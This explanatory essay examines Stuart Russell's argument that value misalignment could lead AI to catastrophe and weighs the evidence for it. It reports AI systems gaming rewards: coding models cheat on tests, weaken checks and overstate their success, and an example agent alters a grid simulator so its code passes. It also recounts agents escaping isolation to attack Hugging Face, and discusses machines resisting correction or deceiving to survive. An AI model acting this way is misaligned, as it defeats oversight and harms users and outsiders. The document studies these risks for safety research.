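# Value misalignment as a route from AI to catastrophe: Stuart Russell's account, the paths it could take, and the evidence

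## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Value misalignment is a difference between the objective an AI system pursues and what the people affected care about. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, thinks this is the main danger from advanced AI. On his account, the danger comes from a machine's competence and doesn't require the machine to be malicious or conscious. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, uses the example of a chess program, which beats a human player by being better at chess, whether or not it feels anything.

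### Agents, objectives and the standard model

In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell (2022) defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts. People, corporations and thermostats are all agents in this sense. An agent's objective is whatever its behaviour is directed at. Early AI researchers took their idea of intelligence from philosophy and economics, where an action is rational if you can expect it to achieve your objectives, and applied it to machines.

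In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people fix the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A car's route planner works this way. It perceives the car's position and the state of the roads, and it acts by giving directions. The driver supplies the goal, which is the destination, and the designers supply a cost function, such as minutes of driving. The program then searches possible sequences of turns for the one that reaches the destination at the lowest total cost.

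Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has the same structure. Somebody has to decide what earns a reward, and the system then learns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Here r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

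The route planner minimizes driving time, which leaves out most of what a driver cares about, such as not waking a baby on the back seat or avoiding a cliff road she hates. This does little harm, because she can ignore the directions and the program cannot stop her. Most of Russell's argument concerns what happens when an AI system can stop people from overriding it.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit the standard model less well. Developers first adjust a network of billions of parameters until it predicts the next word of human-written text well. People then rank the model's answers, and reinforcement learning trains the model to give answers like those ranked highly. The developers choose both training signals, but nobody specifies goals for the finished model. Russell suspects that it picks up human goals along with human language.

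### Turing's remark and Russell's question

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, told a learned society in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human powers. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he added. Russell often quotes the remark and has turned it into a question, asking senators and journalists how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves.

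In his 2022 essay, Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. This definition explains why he puts so much weight on objectives. When a machine's objectives conflict with those of the people around it, the stronger side gets its way, whereas strength matters less if their objectives are compatible. Turing's remark does not mention objectives. Russell writes that he believes Turing had in mind machines pursuing fixed objectives at odds with human benefit, but this is a guess and should carry no authority of its own.

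### The argument in four steps

Russell spreads his case over many texts. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. The objectives that people give to machines, or that machines learn, will differ from what humans care about.
2. A sufficiently capable machine pursuing such an objective will override human correction.
3. People will build and deploy such machines anyway.
4. So catastrophe is likely unless the design of AI changes.

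In its ordinary sense, "catastrophe" means mass death or destruction from which humanity could still recover. Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, reports a 2026 conversation in which Russell illustrated the scale with Chernobyl and Covid. He said the Chernobyl accident killed around four thousand people and cost roughly a trillion dollars in today's terms, and Covid killed twenty million and cost sixteen trillion dollars. A cyberattack that shut down a national power grid for weeks would also be a catastrophe in this sense. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It includes permanent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their future. The argument is chiefly about existential catastrophe, and one could accept it for grid failures while rejecting it for extinction.

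Premises 1 and 2 are the distinctive part of the claim. In an older passage reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, Russell wrote both that a machine's objective may not match human values and that a capable machine will have reason to keep itself running and gather resources. At a summit in New Delhi he shortened this to "a combination of misalignment and competence", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). Neither misalignment nor competence does much damage alone, since a misaligned route planner is only a nuisance and a highly capable machine whose objective exactly matched what people want would be beneficial.

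Russell supports premise 3 by pointing to the economic value of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do well at any task people can do well. In 2022 he estimated that if it gave everyone on Earth a respectable rich-country standard of living, world output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, and the extra income would have a present value of $13.5 quadrillion. He made the same point as an expert witness for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records his opinion that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite the risks. OpenAI objected that he had given no support for the opinion beyond his own word, but the judge admitted it, citing his long experience and his evidence of massive private investment.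 Strong incentives are not enough to establish premise 3, though, because regulators can block what firms have an incentive to do. For example, they mostly stop firms from selling untested medicines.

The premises also don't establish that catastrophe will follow. Under Premise 1, objectives will differ from what humans care about, but the difference could be small. A machine that nobody can correct, but whose objective is nearly right, might produce a world that people would mostly like. Reaching Russell's conclusion requires a further premise, that a powerful optimiser turns small omissions in its objective into large losses. Russell believes this. He writes in the 2022 essay that all it takes is a highly competent machine and people who are imperfect at specifying what they want, and he recalls the stories in which the third wish is always used to undo the first two. These stories are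 weak support for the premise, and much of the dispute over his argument concerns it.

It is harder to tell how strongly Russell means "likely". In 2022 he wrote that the standard model makes a machine takeover "almost inevitable". His fourth opinion in the Musk case was far milder: the risks of AI "could become potentially catastrophic" if nobody addressed them adequately. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California excluded even that opinion because it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of extinction. Russell had not analysed those estimates himself and, as Musk's side confirmed, did not adopt them as his own. The ruling was about what a jury may fairly hear, so it is little evidence of whether the opinion is true. It does expose a weakness, since Russell often cites those estimates in his public speaking.

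Russell makes a better argument in his deposition in the same case. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said he could not tell where the widely quoted figures came from. He compared them with the risk of extinction that humanity would accept as reasonable, which he put near 1 in 100 million a year, and said that nothing he had heard from company heads or other experts gave reason to think the actual risk was anywhere near that low. This claim is much weaker than premise 4 and much easier to defend. It is also enough to support the policy he wants, which would require developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who sat on the New Delhi panel with him, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years" but wanted work on the vulnerabilities to start now. Her tone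 differs from Russell's, but her forecast does not contradict the four-step argument, which sets no date.

The last clause of premise 4 matters as much to Russell as the warning. He wants machines without a fixed objective. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) lists the three principles he proposes. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible; it starts out uncertain what those preferences are; and it learns about them from human behaviour. The mathematical version is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one reward function but only the human knows what it is. The robot therefore has a reason to ask, to defer and, under certain assumptions, to let people switch it off. This redesign mainly targets premise 2. Premise 1 remains true in a mild form, since the machine will still sometimes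 be wrong about what people want, but it has a reason to accept correction.

Enfeeblement is the decline of human skill, motivation and understanding as machines take over the work that sustained them. It does not require machines to seize control, so it does not depend on premise 2. Russell told NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that people could lose control by a fast route, in which machines turn on them, or by a slow one, in which people gradually hand over the running of civilisation while their own abilities decline. The redesign may not help with the slow route. In the 2022 essay, Russell raises enfeeblement only after supposing that researchers have solved the technical problem. He suggests that well-designed machines might then urge people to exert themselves, and that people might respond by building slightly more obliging machines.

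### What Russell means by "values"

Critics have asked what right scientists such as Russell have to decide which human values a machine encodes. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he replies that the question confuses two senses of "value". In everyday speech, values are what people use to settle moral dilemmas. Russell uses the word as it is used in economics and AI, to mean roughly utility, a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He would rather speak of preferences to avoid the confusion.

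In the 2022 essay, he writes of "preferences among lotteries over complete futures." A complete future is everything that happens from now on. A lottery is a set of such futures with a probability attached to each. Any real choice is between lotteries, since nobody knows how things will turn out. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, one can give every future f a number U(f) such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value, Σ p(f)U(f), where p(f) is the probability of f. One condition is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

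U reflects a person's moral convictions in the same way as her tastes. If she cares about strangers, she gives low numbers to futures in which strangers suffer. The machine has to learn her U, but it doesn't need a moral code of its own. The futures have to be complete because an objective that covers only part of the future, such as a quick arrival, gives no weight to anything else that happens.

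Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton think this is the wrong target. Their 2024 paper, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, makes two kinds of objection to what they call the preferentist approach. The first is that preferences don't fully describe what people value. A ranking of outcomes can record that someone prefers telling a friend the truth to flattering him, but not the thought that flattery would be a betrayal. A utility function also puts every good on one scale, and some goods may have no common scale. A man torn between caring for his father and taking a job abroad may have no common measure for the two, and that need not mean he is confused.

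They also object on normative grounds, arguing that rational agents do not have to maximise expected utility and that the theory provides no way to distinguish acceptable preferences from vile ones. They propose that developers align each system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the system's stakeholders negotiate those standards.

Russell had granted much of this two years earlier, but drew a different conclusion. In the 2022 essay he accepts that people's actions often fail to reflect their preferences, and that preferences change with experience, so a machine might have to choose between what a person wants in 2022 and what she will want in 2035. He also worries that a machine could mould people into wanting what is easy to supply. He notes that researchers can extend assistance games to several humans, but that they have yet to solve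 how to weigh one person's preferences against another's, or what to do about people who want others to suffer or merely want to be better off than their neighbours. More recently he told Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, that an AI unsure of its goal should act in the interests of all humanity and not of one user alone (*TI pioneer*). This settles whose preferences count but not how to combine them, which is the main philosophical difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would leave that to people to settle by negotiating standards.

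The dispute makes little difference to the warning itself. Human extinction would frustrate nearly everyone's preferences and breach any standard that people might agree on for an assistant, so premise 1 holds whichever target is used. The dispute matters more for Russell's remedy, a machine that defers because it is uncertain about human preferences. If preferences are a poor stand-in for what people care about, the machine could become confident about them and still be wrong about what matters.

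### His own wording in the Senate

Russell set out his position for the US Senate twice in 2023, in testimony in July and in a statement for a forum in December. In both, he asks how people can keep power over machines more powerful than they are, and warns that building human-level AI with present knowledge risks catastrophe, up to and including extinction. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), the December text, condenses the testimony and adds that Turing thought the problem of control could not be solved.

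Neither text sorts the danger into company races, state races and enfeeblement. Company competition appears in the statement that eight organisations raised $20 billion in the first three months of 2023 expressly to build human-level AI. Neither text mentions a race between states. Russell instead argues that every state has a clear interest in keeping AI safe and under human control, so agreement should be possible, as it was on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The July text has one sentence on enfeeblement, which Russell calls crucial but outside the hearing's subject, and the December text has none. He has discussed all three elsewhere, at very different lengths, and this report uses the division into paths to organise those remarks.

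He describes both "explicit misalignment" and "implicit misalignment" in the two statements, though he doesn't use those terms there either. Explicit misalignment is what he calls the King Midas problem, in which a system pursues a fixed objective that people specified wrongly. In implicit misalignment, which he thinks is worse, language models learn to imitate humans and may absorb human goals in the process, and their makers can't tell what those goals are.

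That second worry was new. As late as 2022, Russell wrote that the dangerous objectives would be ones people had put into machines, and that there was no need to imagine machines generating their own. He also expected AI to move back within a decade from end-to-end deep learning towards modular systems that were built on logic and probability and that people could inspect. Developers kept scaling up language models instead. At the New Delhi summit, according to Mint, he called training such models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe".

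## Objectives that people state wrongly

In explicit misalignment, the machine does what people asked, but they asked for the wrong thing or left something out. Quanta Magazine reports a minor case from San Francisco, where the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh often got stuck behind stalled self-driving cars. Their programmers had told them to avoid moving objects, so they stopped for things like a plastic bag in the wind.

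A misstated objective differs from a software bug. A program with a bug departs from its specification, and its designers can repair it by making the code match. The stalled car's code may have matched its specification already. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot's reward function to an employment contract, since neither covers every situation, and concludes that better engineering alone will not remove the problem.

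Misuse is also different, because the machine's objective is exactly what the user wants. A thief who has a program guess passwords has stated his objective correctly, and the harm falls on somebody else. A machine also isn't misaligned just because it is bad at its task. A chess program that loses to beginners has the right objective but too little skill. A rough test is to imagine the same machine with more ability. The chess program would serve its owner better, whereas a machine with a wrong objective would often do more damage.

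### Midas and the missing clause

Russell's standard illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because that included his food. Midas did want gold, but his wish left out his need for food, which he took for granted. Russell is concerned with mistakes of this kind that nobody can reverse. In a passage that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, he attributes the risk to the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of running an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objective.

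Russell's climate example, from his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, is about people who try to avoid Midas's mistake. Governments ask an AI system to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and specify that the by-products must be non-toxic and that no fish may be harmed. The system finds a catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which nobody had thought to rule out, and people suffocate.

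The error in both stories is an omission, which is unsurprising. People ask for what they lack and forget to mention what they already have, and a reviewer is more likely to notice a wrong goal on a list than a missing one. Some things are also hard to put into a formula. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, spent a day a week for six years at the self-driving car company Waymo. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), she recalls trying to define when a car should cross a double line, which is illegal in California but sometimes what everyone would want.

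### What happens to the things left out

An omission from an objective need not do harm; a machine told to make tea might leave the rest of the kitchen as it was. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an omission does cause harm. Both were then at the Berkeley research centre that Russell set up, so their result develops his view and doesn't independently test it, though anyone can check the proofs.

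Suppose, for example, that people care about two goods, in amounts x and y, and the true value of a situation to them is √x + √y, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the last. Both goods draw on a shared budget, x + y ≤ 10. People tell the machine to raise x and don't mention y. At the start x = 1 and y = 5, so four units of the budget are unused.

| Stage | Measured score (x) | Omitted good (y) | True value (√x + √y) |
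|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 3.24 |
| Budget fully used | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Most of y gone | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

While there is slack, the machine can raise x without touching y, and true value climbs from 3.24 to 4.47. After that, it can raise x only by taking from y, and true value falls at an increasing rate. The first four units taken from y together lower it by 0.47, and the last one lowers it by 0.84. True value ends slightly below where it started. The machine's measured score rises throughout, so a supervisor who watched only x would see steady improvement.

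Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result about objectives that include only some of the attributes people value. In their model, people always prefer more of every attribute, but increasing one leaves less room to increase the others. If the machine keeps optimising and the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its lowest possible level. This is because, if an omitted attribute were still above that level, the machine could reduce it slightly to increase one in the objective, so it would not have finished optimising.

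How bad this is depends on how low an omitted attribute can go. In the example y cannot go below zero, and people end up only about 2% worse off than at the start. The second and better-known theorem is about unlimited loss. It assumes, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, however low a level of wellbeing one picks, optimisation will push people down to it or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The example shows this if the square roots are replaced with natural logarithms, which fall without limit as their argument approaches zero. True value then starts at 1.61, peaks at 3.22 and has dropped to −4.6 by the time y is down to 0.001.

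This partly supports the premise missing from Russell's argument, that a powerful optimiser turns small omissions into large losses. The premise looks right for things like food and oxygen, whose minimum is far below what people need to survive, but it doesn't follow for things people could do without. The theorem also assumes an objective that can never be satisfied, since more x always counts as better. A machine told to fetch one cup of coffee doesn't appear to have such an objective, so it would have less reason to reduce everything else to its minimum.

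People in the basic model also never change the objective after setting it, and the outlook improves a great deal if they can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is a machine that keeps everything the objective leaves out at its present level. In the example, it would keep y at 5, stop at x = 5 and leave people at the best point they can reach. But it is hard to specify that a large and unknown set of things should stay constant.

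The other remedy is for people to revise the objective as they go. They compare how much true value each good adds per unit of budget, which in the example is 1/(2√x) for x and 1/(2√y) for y. At the start these are 0.50 and 0.22, so people were right to tell the machine to raise x. At x = y = 5 they are equal, and people should stop it. This provably helps if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often people check, and does not hinder people from changing its objective. So a badly stated objective is mostly a nuisance while correction works, and the argument for catastrophe depends on Russell's second premise, that a capable machine will override correction.

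### How much a designer would have to say

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) conclude in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a designer would have to give a very capable machine an impractically large amount of information about her preferences before it was safe to let the machine pursue them at full strength.

Consequentialist objectives score outcomes, regardless of how the machine reached them. The alternative is to score actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also leaves the machine free to use any means.

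In their model, the designer's true preferences give each outcome a reward between −1 and 1. She can't write these preferences down in full, so she gives the machine a proxy reward once, before it learns how its environment works. The machine then learns the environment completely and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the value of a policy chosen in complete ignorance, such as that of an untrained humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is the value that results when a highly capable machine maximises a reward function unrelated to anything the designer wants, and so rearranges the world arbitrarily. They take the second to be near zero and the first to be well above it. A catastrophe is performance below some safety threshold between them. That covers outcomes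 much worse than having no AI, but a catastrophe need not mean extinction.

If the machine does at least as well as the threshold, their main theorem gives

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here I is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true preferences, V† is the safety threshold, and V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of true reward in the second baseline. D(a ‖ b) measures how far apart two probabilities are and equals a log₂(a/b) + (1−a) log₂((1−a)/(1−b)). Finally, p is the probability that a capable machine would succeed at bringing about the outcome that is easiest to bring about on purpose, averaged over the environments it might find itself in.

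The factor 1/p arises because the machine may find that it can't reach the first good outcome the designer describes. She therefore has to list fallbacks, and on average she needs to describe about 1/p outcomes in total. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent. They suggest that a full description of everything the agent might go on to see could run to terabytes, and that the list of fallbacks might need millions or billions of entries.

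These are guesses, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If the threshold is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the bound is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is small compared with the text that developers use to train a language model. The bound is prohibitive only if the chance of reaching a safe outcome by luck is also astronomically small.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a machine that learns that one outcome is terrible learns nothing about any other. Taken literally, this is false, since anyone who knows that a flood in Leeds is bad can guess the same about York. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, with the machine generalising perfectly within each group and not at all between them. The authors argue that the machine would still need a huge amount of information.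 But how well machines generalise about human preferences is an empirical question, and probably the main point that someone who rejects their conclusion would dispute.

Marklund and colleagues' example of a failure is easier to accept than their numbers. In it, a utility company has an agent maintain the code that runs a power grid, and scores it on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The score improves while the risk of a large blackout grows. The company could patch this fault once it noticed. They concede that no single bad outcome is inevitable, but say there are too many to list in advance.

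Limiting capability helps, and a theorem called Goldilocks' Law describes how. In its setup, the machine is penalized for straying from the harmless policies of the first baseline, and a parameter sets how strongly it pursues the proxy. At the maximum setting, a proxy that carries little information leads to catastrophe. But, given a mild technical condition, for any amount of information above zero there is some proxy and some setting at which the machine does better than the harmless baseline. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. The theorem shows that a good setting exists but not how to find it, and a company that lowers the setting also gives up some of what it hoped to gain.

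The result covers only objectives fixed in advance, and it leaves open whether continually updating the objective would avoid the problem. It also leaves open what happens with systems that developers train and then freeze, which is how most AI products work today. A frozen model doesn't explicitly maximise anything when people use it, although it may behave as if it did.

### Reward hacking in current models

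Reward hacking is scoring well on the stated measure by means that defeat its purpose. Researchers have collected examples for years, such as a boat in a racing game that circled to pick up bonuses and never finished the race. Most of these examples were harmless, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. Since 2025, however, the most capable commercial models have often hacked rewards in tasks that resemble real work.

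Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, brings the recent measurements together. He wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has argued for many years that advanced AI threatens human survival, so one should expect the selection to lean towards alarming cases. The measurements themselves come from several groups:

- METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, varied the instructions on one task in 2025. With the original wording the model cheated in 80% of runs. A request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended gave 95%, and "Please do not cheat" gave 80% again.
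- In early 2026, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of a coding test called MirrorCode.
- Cursor, a maker of programming software, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard coding benchmark in June 2026. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.
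- Transluce, a research lab, looked at transcripts of real coding sessions, outside any test. It found high rates of overstated success and of weakened checks, and nearly 2% of the transcripts were severe cases.

The second figure comes from a pilot exercise involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, because they cover different models and tasks and rest on different definitions of cheating. The Cursor figure is the least worrying, because a human programmer who found an existing fix and used it would usually be doing her job well. Doing so is cheating here only because the benchmark was supposed to measure something else. The Transluce figure is much smaller but matters more for Russell's argument, since it comes from people trying to get work done.

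Russell's argument also suggests that the problem should get worse as machines get better at optimising, but the evidence is mixed. Rogero reports that Cursor found more cheating in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Of two benchmarks, ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern except among Claude models, while SpecBench showed less cheating in more capable models. He thinks the cheating has clearly become more sophisticated, and the cases he lists support that. How often models cheat may depend more on how each company trains them and how hard the task is than on how capable they are. One benchmark found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions.

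Some failures of this sort are merely odd. In April 2026 OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. The company had built a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The program happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures, so its scores only partly measured the personality OpenAI wanted.

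The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, was much more serious. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and some of the agents broke out and attacked the company. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

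The investigators concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not at stealing answers. Many of the agents involved had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, a flaw the benchmark's makers had not noticed, so these agents could pass only by fooling the scorer. Summarizing the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents most often said they joined to learn about the scorer, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

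These conclusions about motive rest on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what drove them. The team relied heavily on AI tools, which it called often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the scope and could redact the text, although METR reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

Even with those caveats, this is the closest real event to Russell's story so far. A score served as a proxy for skill at a defined task, the score did not account for the interests of outsiders, and capable systems harmed an outsider while pursuing it. But the event fits explicit misalignment imperfectly, because the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and went ahead anyway. Although a better-written task would have avoided the situation that led to this attack, it wouldn't explain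 why the agents put so much weight on passing the test. Part of the reason may be that they acquired goals in training that nobody stated.

### Recommender systems

Russell's favourite everyday example is the recommender system, the software that decides which video or post a person sees next. The objective of YouTube's recommender was viewing time. In its introduction to a podcast interview with him, the careers charity 80,000 Hours says the system reportedly nudged users towards extreme political views because that made it easier to keep them watching.

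Elsewhere Russell proposes a more specific mechanism, in which a system that earns clicks does better with people whose clicks it can predict. It can improve its predictions by learning a person's tastes or by changing them until they are easier to predict, and he suggests that people with extreme views are more predictable. Training on long-run engagement could reward a system for changing someone's tastes over months, but training only on the next click, where the discount factor γ is effectively zero, would not.

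Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also illustrate the problem with a recommender. They suppose a designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but rewards the system only for the first two. Overall value rises, levels off and then drops quickly, and the same happens whichever two are rewarded. But they chose the value function and the constraint themselves, so the example shows how such a failure could happen and is not evidence that it did.

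Field experiments give the polarisation story limited support. Andrew Guess and colleagues, in *Science* in 2023, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, so the ranking did hold their attention, but their political polarisation did not change significantly. In a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested a more targeted change. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, they showed users of X more or less content hostile to the other party, and feelings towards that party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

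So what a feed shows can affect people slightly, but switching from engagement ranking to chronological order did not measurably reduce polarisation. Neither experiment tests Russell's mechanism directly. The people in the 2020 study had already used ranked feeds for years, and three months may be too short to undo a slow change. To test the mechanism properly, researchers would have to find out whether long exposure makes people more predictable and whether the system's training rewarded that. Until they do, his account of recommenders is a reasonable hypothesis, which he tends to present with more confidence than the evidence supports.

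The example is also weak because a company that earns money from viewing time may have stated its objective quite accurately. The objective is misaligned with users and society, but the people who wrote it got roughly what they wanted, unlike Midas, whose wish harmed him. That makes the case closer to an ordinary conflict of interest, such as a factory polluting a river, and the remedy might be regulation or a different business model.

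### Understanding an intention and pursuing it

Many people think language models have made the Midas problem obsolete. Midas's wish went wrong because it was taken literally. A modern chatbot given the request about the oceans would infer, without being told, that people need oxygen. If a machine can fill in the unstated conditions itself, nobody has to write a complete specification.

Part of this is right, as Dragan acknowledges. Around 2015 she worried about a robot that is told to clean a room and finds a carefully built house of cards there. She couldn't see how it would learn to leave the cards alone. Now she can ask Google's Gemini model and get the answer that the person probably cares about them.

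As a result, she now worries that the model may know what people want, "but that's not the optimization target we give it". Developers still train models against a reward built from human feedback or automatic tests, and that reward can be wrong in ways the model can recognise. Her example is a coding assistant that gets good feedback whenever a change it wrote goes into use. The reward then favours changes with subtle faults that reviewers miss, as long as they go into use, even if the model knows that its users would object to the faults.

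The same gap exists between people. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, treats alignment as a case of the principal–agent problem, which arises when one party acts on another's behalf with different interests and better information. He argues that alignment in any demanding sense requires language, because only language can carry enough information between the two. If he is right, language models meet a necessary condition that earlier systems did not. The condition isn't sufficient, because an agent can understand what someone wants and still have a reason to act against it. In one of his examples, a mechanic may profit from unnecessary repairs, though the mechanic would understand that the car's owner doesn't want to pay for them.

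The reward hacking results support Dragan's reply. METR plainly asked the model to use only the intended methods, and it still cheated in 95% of runs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were going beyond their tasks. However, only a small share of the real coding sessions that Transluce examined contained severe cases, so current training seems to get models to act on what people mean much of the time in everyday use.

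An obvious next step is to ask the model what people would want and reward behaviour that matches its answer. Dragan calls this promising but thinks it isn't ready. She describes asking a model whether it would make people merely believe they were happy if making them really happy were too difficult. It answered no when it had to answer yes or no and then explain, but yes when it had to answer only yes or no. That was in 2024 and newer models may well be more consistent, but answers that change with the phrasing of the question would be a poor target for strong optimisation.

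She also argues that better understanding makes misreadings rarer but the remaining failures harder to catch, which makes the objection less reassuring. A machine that misunderstands its instructions has no reason to hide what it is doing, so people will probably see the mistake and correct it. But if a machine knows people would object and pursues its objective anyway, it can succeed on a large scale only by concealing its actions or preventing people from stopping it.

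## Goals that machines absorb in training

Implicit misalignment arises when training gives a system goals that nobody stated and that differ from what people care about. The designers may have chosen every training signal sensibly, so there may be no faulty instruction to find and correct. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may be an example.

A model could absorb goals through imitation, when it learns to copy people who have goals. It could also absorb them through reinforcement learning, when the rewards favour behaviour that several different goals would produce. Russell writes mainly about imitation.

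### The imitation argument

Training a model to predict text is a form of imitation learning, in which one system learns to reproduce the behaviour of another. Each word a person writes is a decision, and Russell points out in his Senate testimony that larger purposes guide these decisions, such as winning an election, selling a product or persuading someone to marry. A model that predicts a candidate's speech well has to track, in some form, what the candidate wants to achieve.

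The next step is to apply Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, argues that if goals produced the text, a system trained to reproduce it will probably contain something resembling those goals. Chess shows why this is plausible. A list of a grandmaster's moves in a million positions would be enormous, whereas a program that looks for ways to reach checkmate is short and also handles positions not on the list.

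Russell then claims that the model will pursue these goals "on their own account", without trying to help anyone else achieve them. His evidence is a February 2023 conversation between Kevin Roose of the New York Times and the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, declared its love for Roose, told him his marriage was loveless, and returned to the subject for pages while he tried to talk about garden rakes. Russell says that wanting to marry someone is a normal goal for a person but a deviant one for a machine.

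The transcript also fits an explanation that assumes less, in which the conversation had come to resemble a story about a lovelorn machine and the model continued the story. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts and then clearing the model's memory of them. That would make more sense as a fix for conversations that go off course than for a lasting desire.

In his testimony, Russell describes the acquired goals as "modes". A multilingual model learns French and English from mixed data, and the prompt determines which language it uses. Russell suggests that something in a conversation similarly activates a goal, and the model then selects words that serve that goal. The goals need not be consistent, so a model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

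This makes the claim more believable but weakens its link to catastrophe. Occam's razor supports a system that can represent the purposes of millions of writers and switch between them. It doesn't obviously support a system with one settled purpose, because a model with a fixed opinion on global warming would be worse at predicting what the other side writes. A machine that resists correction over months would seem to need an objective that lasts as long. Modes are more worrying in agents, because a single conversation may be a task that runs for days with access to other computers.

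*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, gives a version of the argument that avoids this difficulty. In this version, an AI could be dangerous without a lasting goal if it took on an unsuitable personality at a bad moment. Human text covers a vast range of personalities, and many of them, in an AI's position, would deceive people and disobey instructions to gain freedom or survive. Developers try to write inputs that evoke a benevolent personality, but nobody knows how to guarantee one in every context.

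Russell has been open about his own uncertainty. He told CNN in 2023 that nobody knows whether language models have internal goals at all.

### Common and indexical goals

In his talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Russell argues that a machine that copies human goals would want the same outcomes as humans only for some kinds of goal. Some goals are common, such as painting a wall or mitigating climate change, and everyone is content whoever does the work. Others are indexical, which means they refer to whoever holds them. When Russell wants coffee, he wants to drink it himself. A robot that copied this goal exactly would want to drink the coffee itself, which would do nothing for him.

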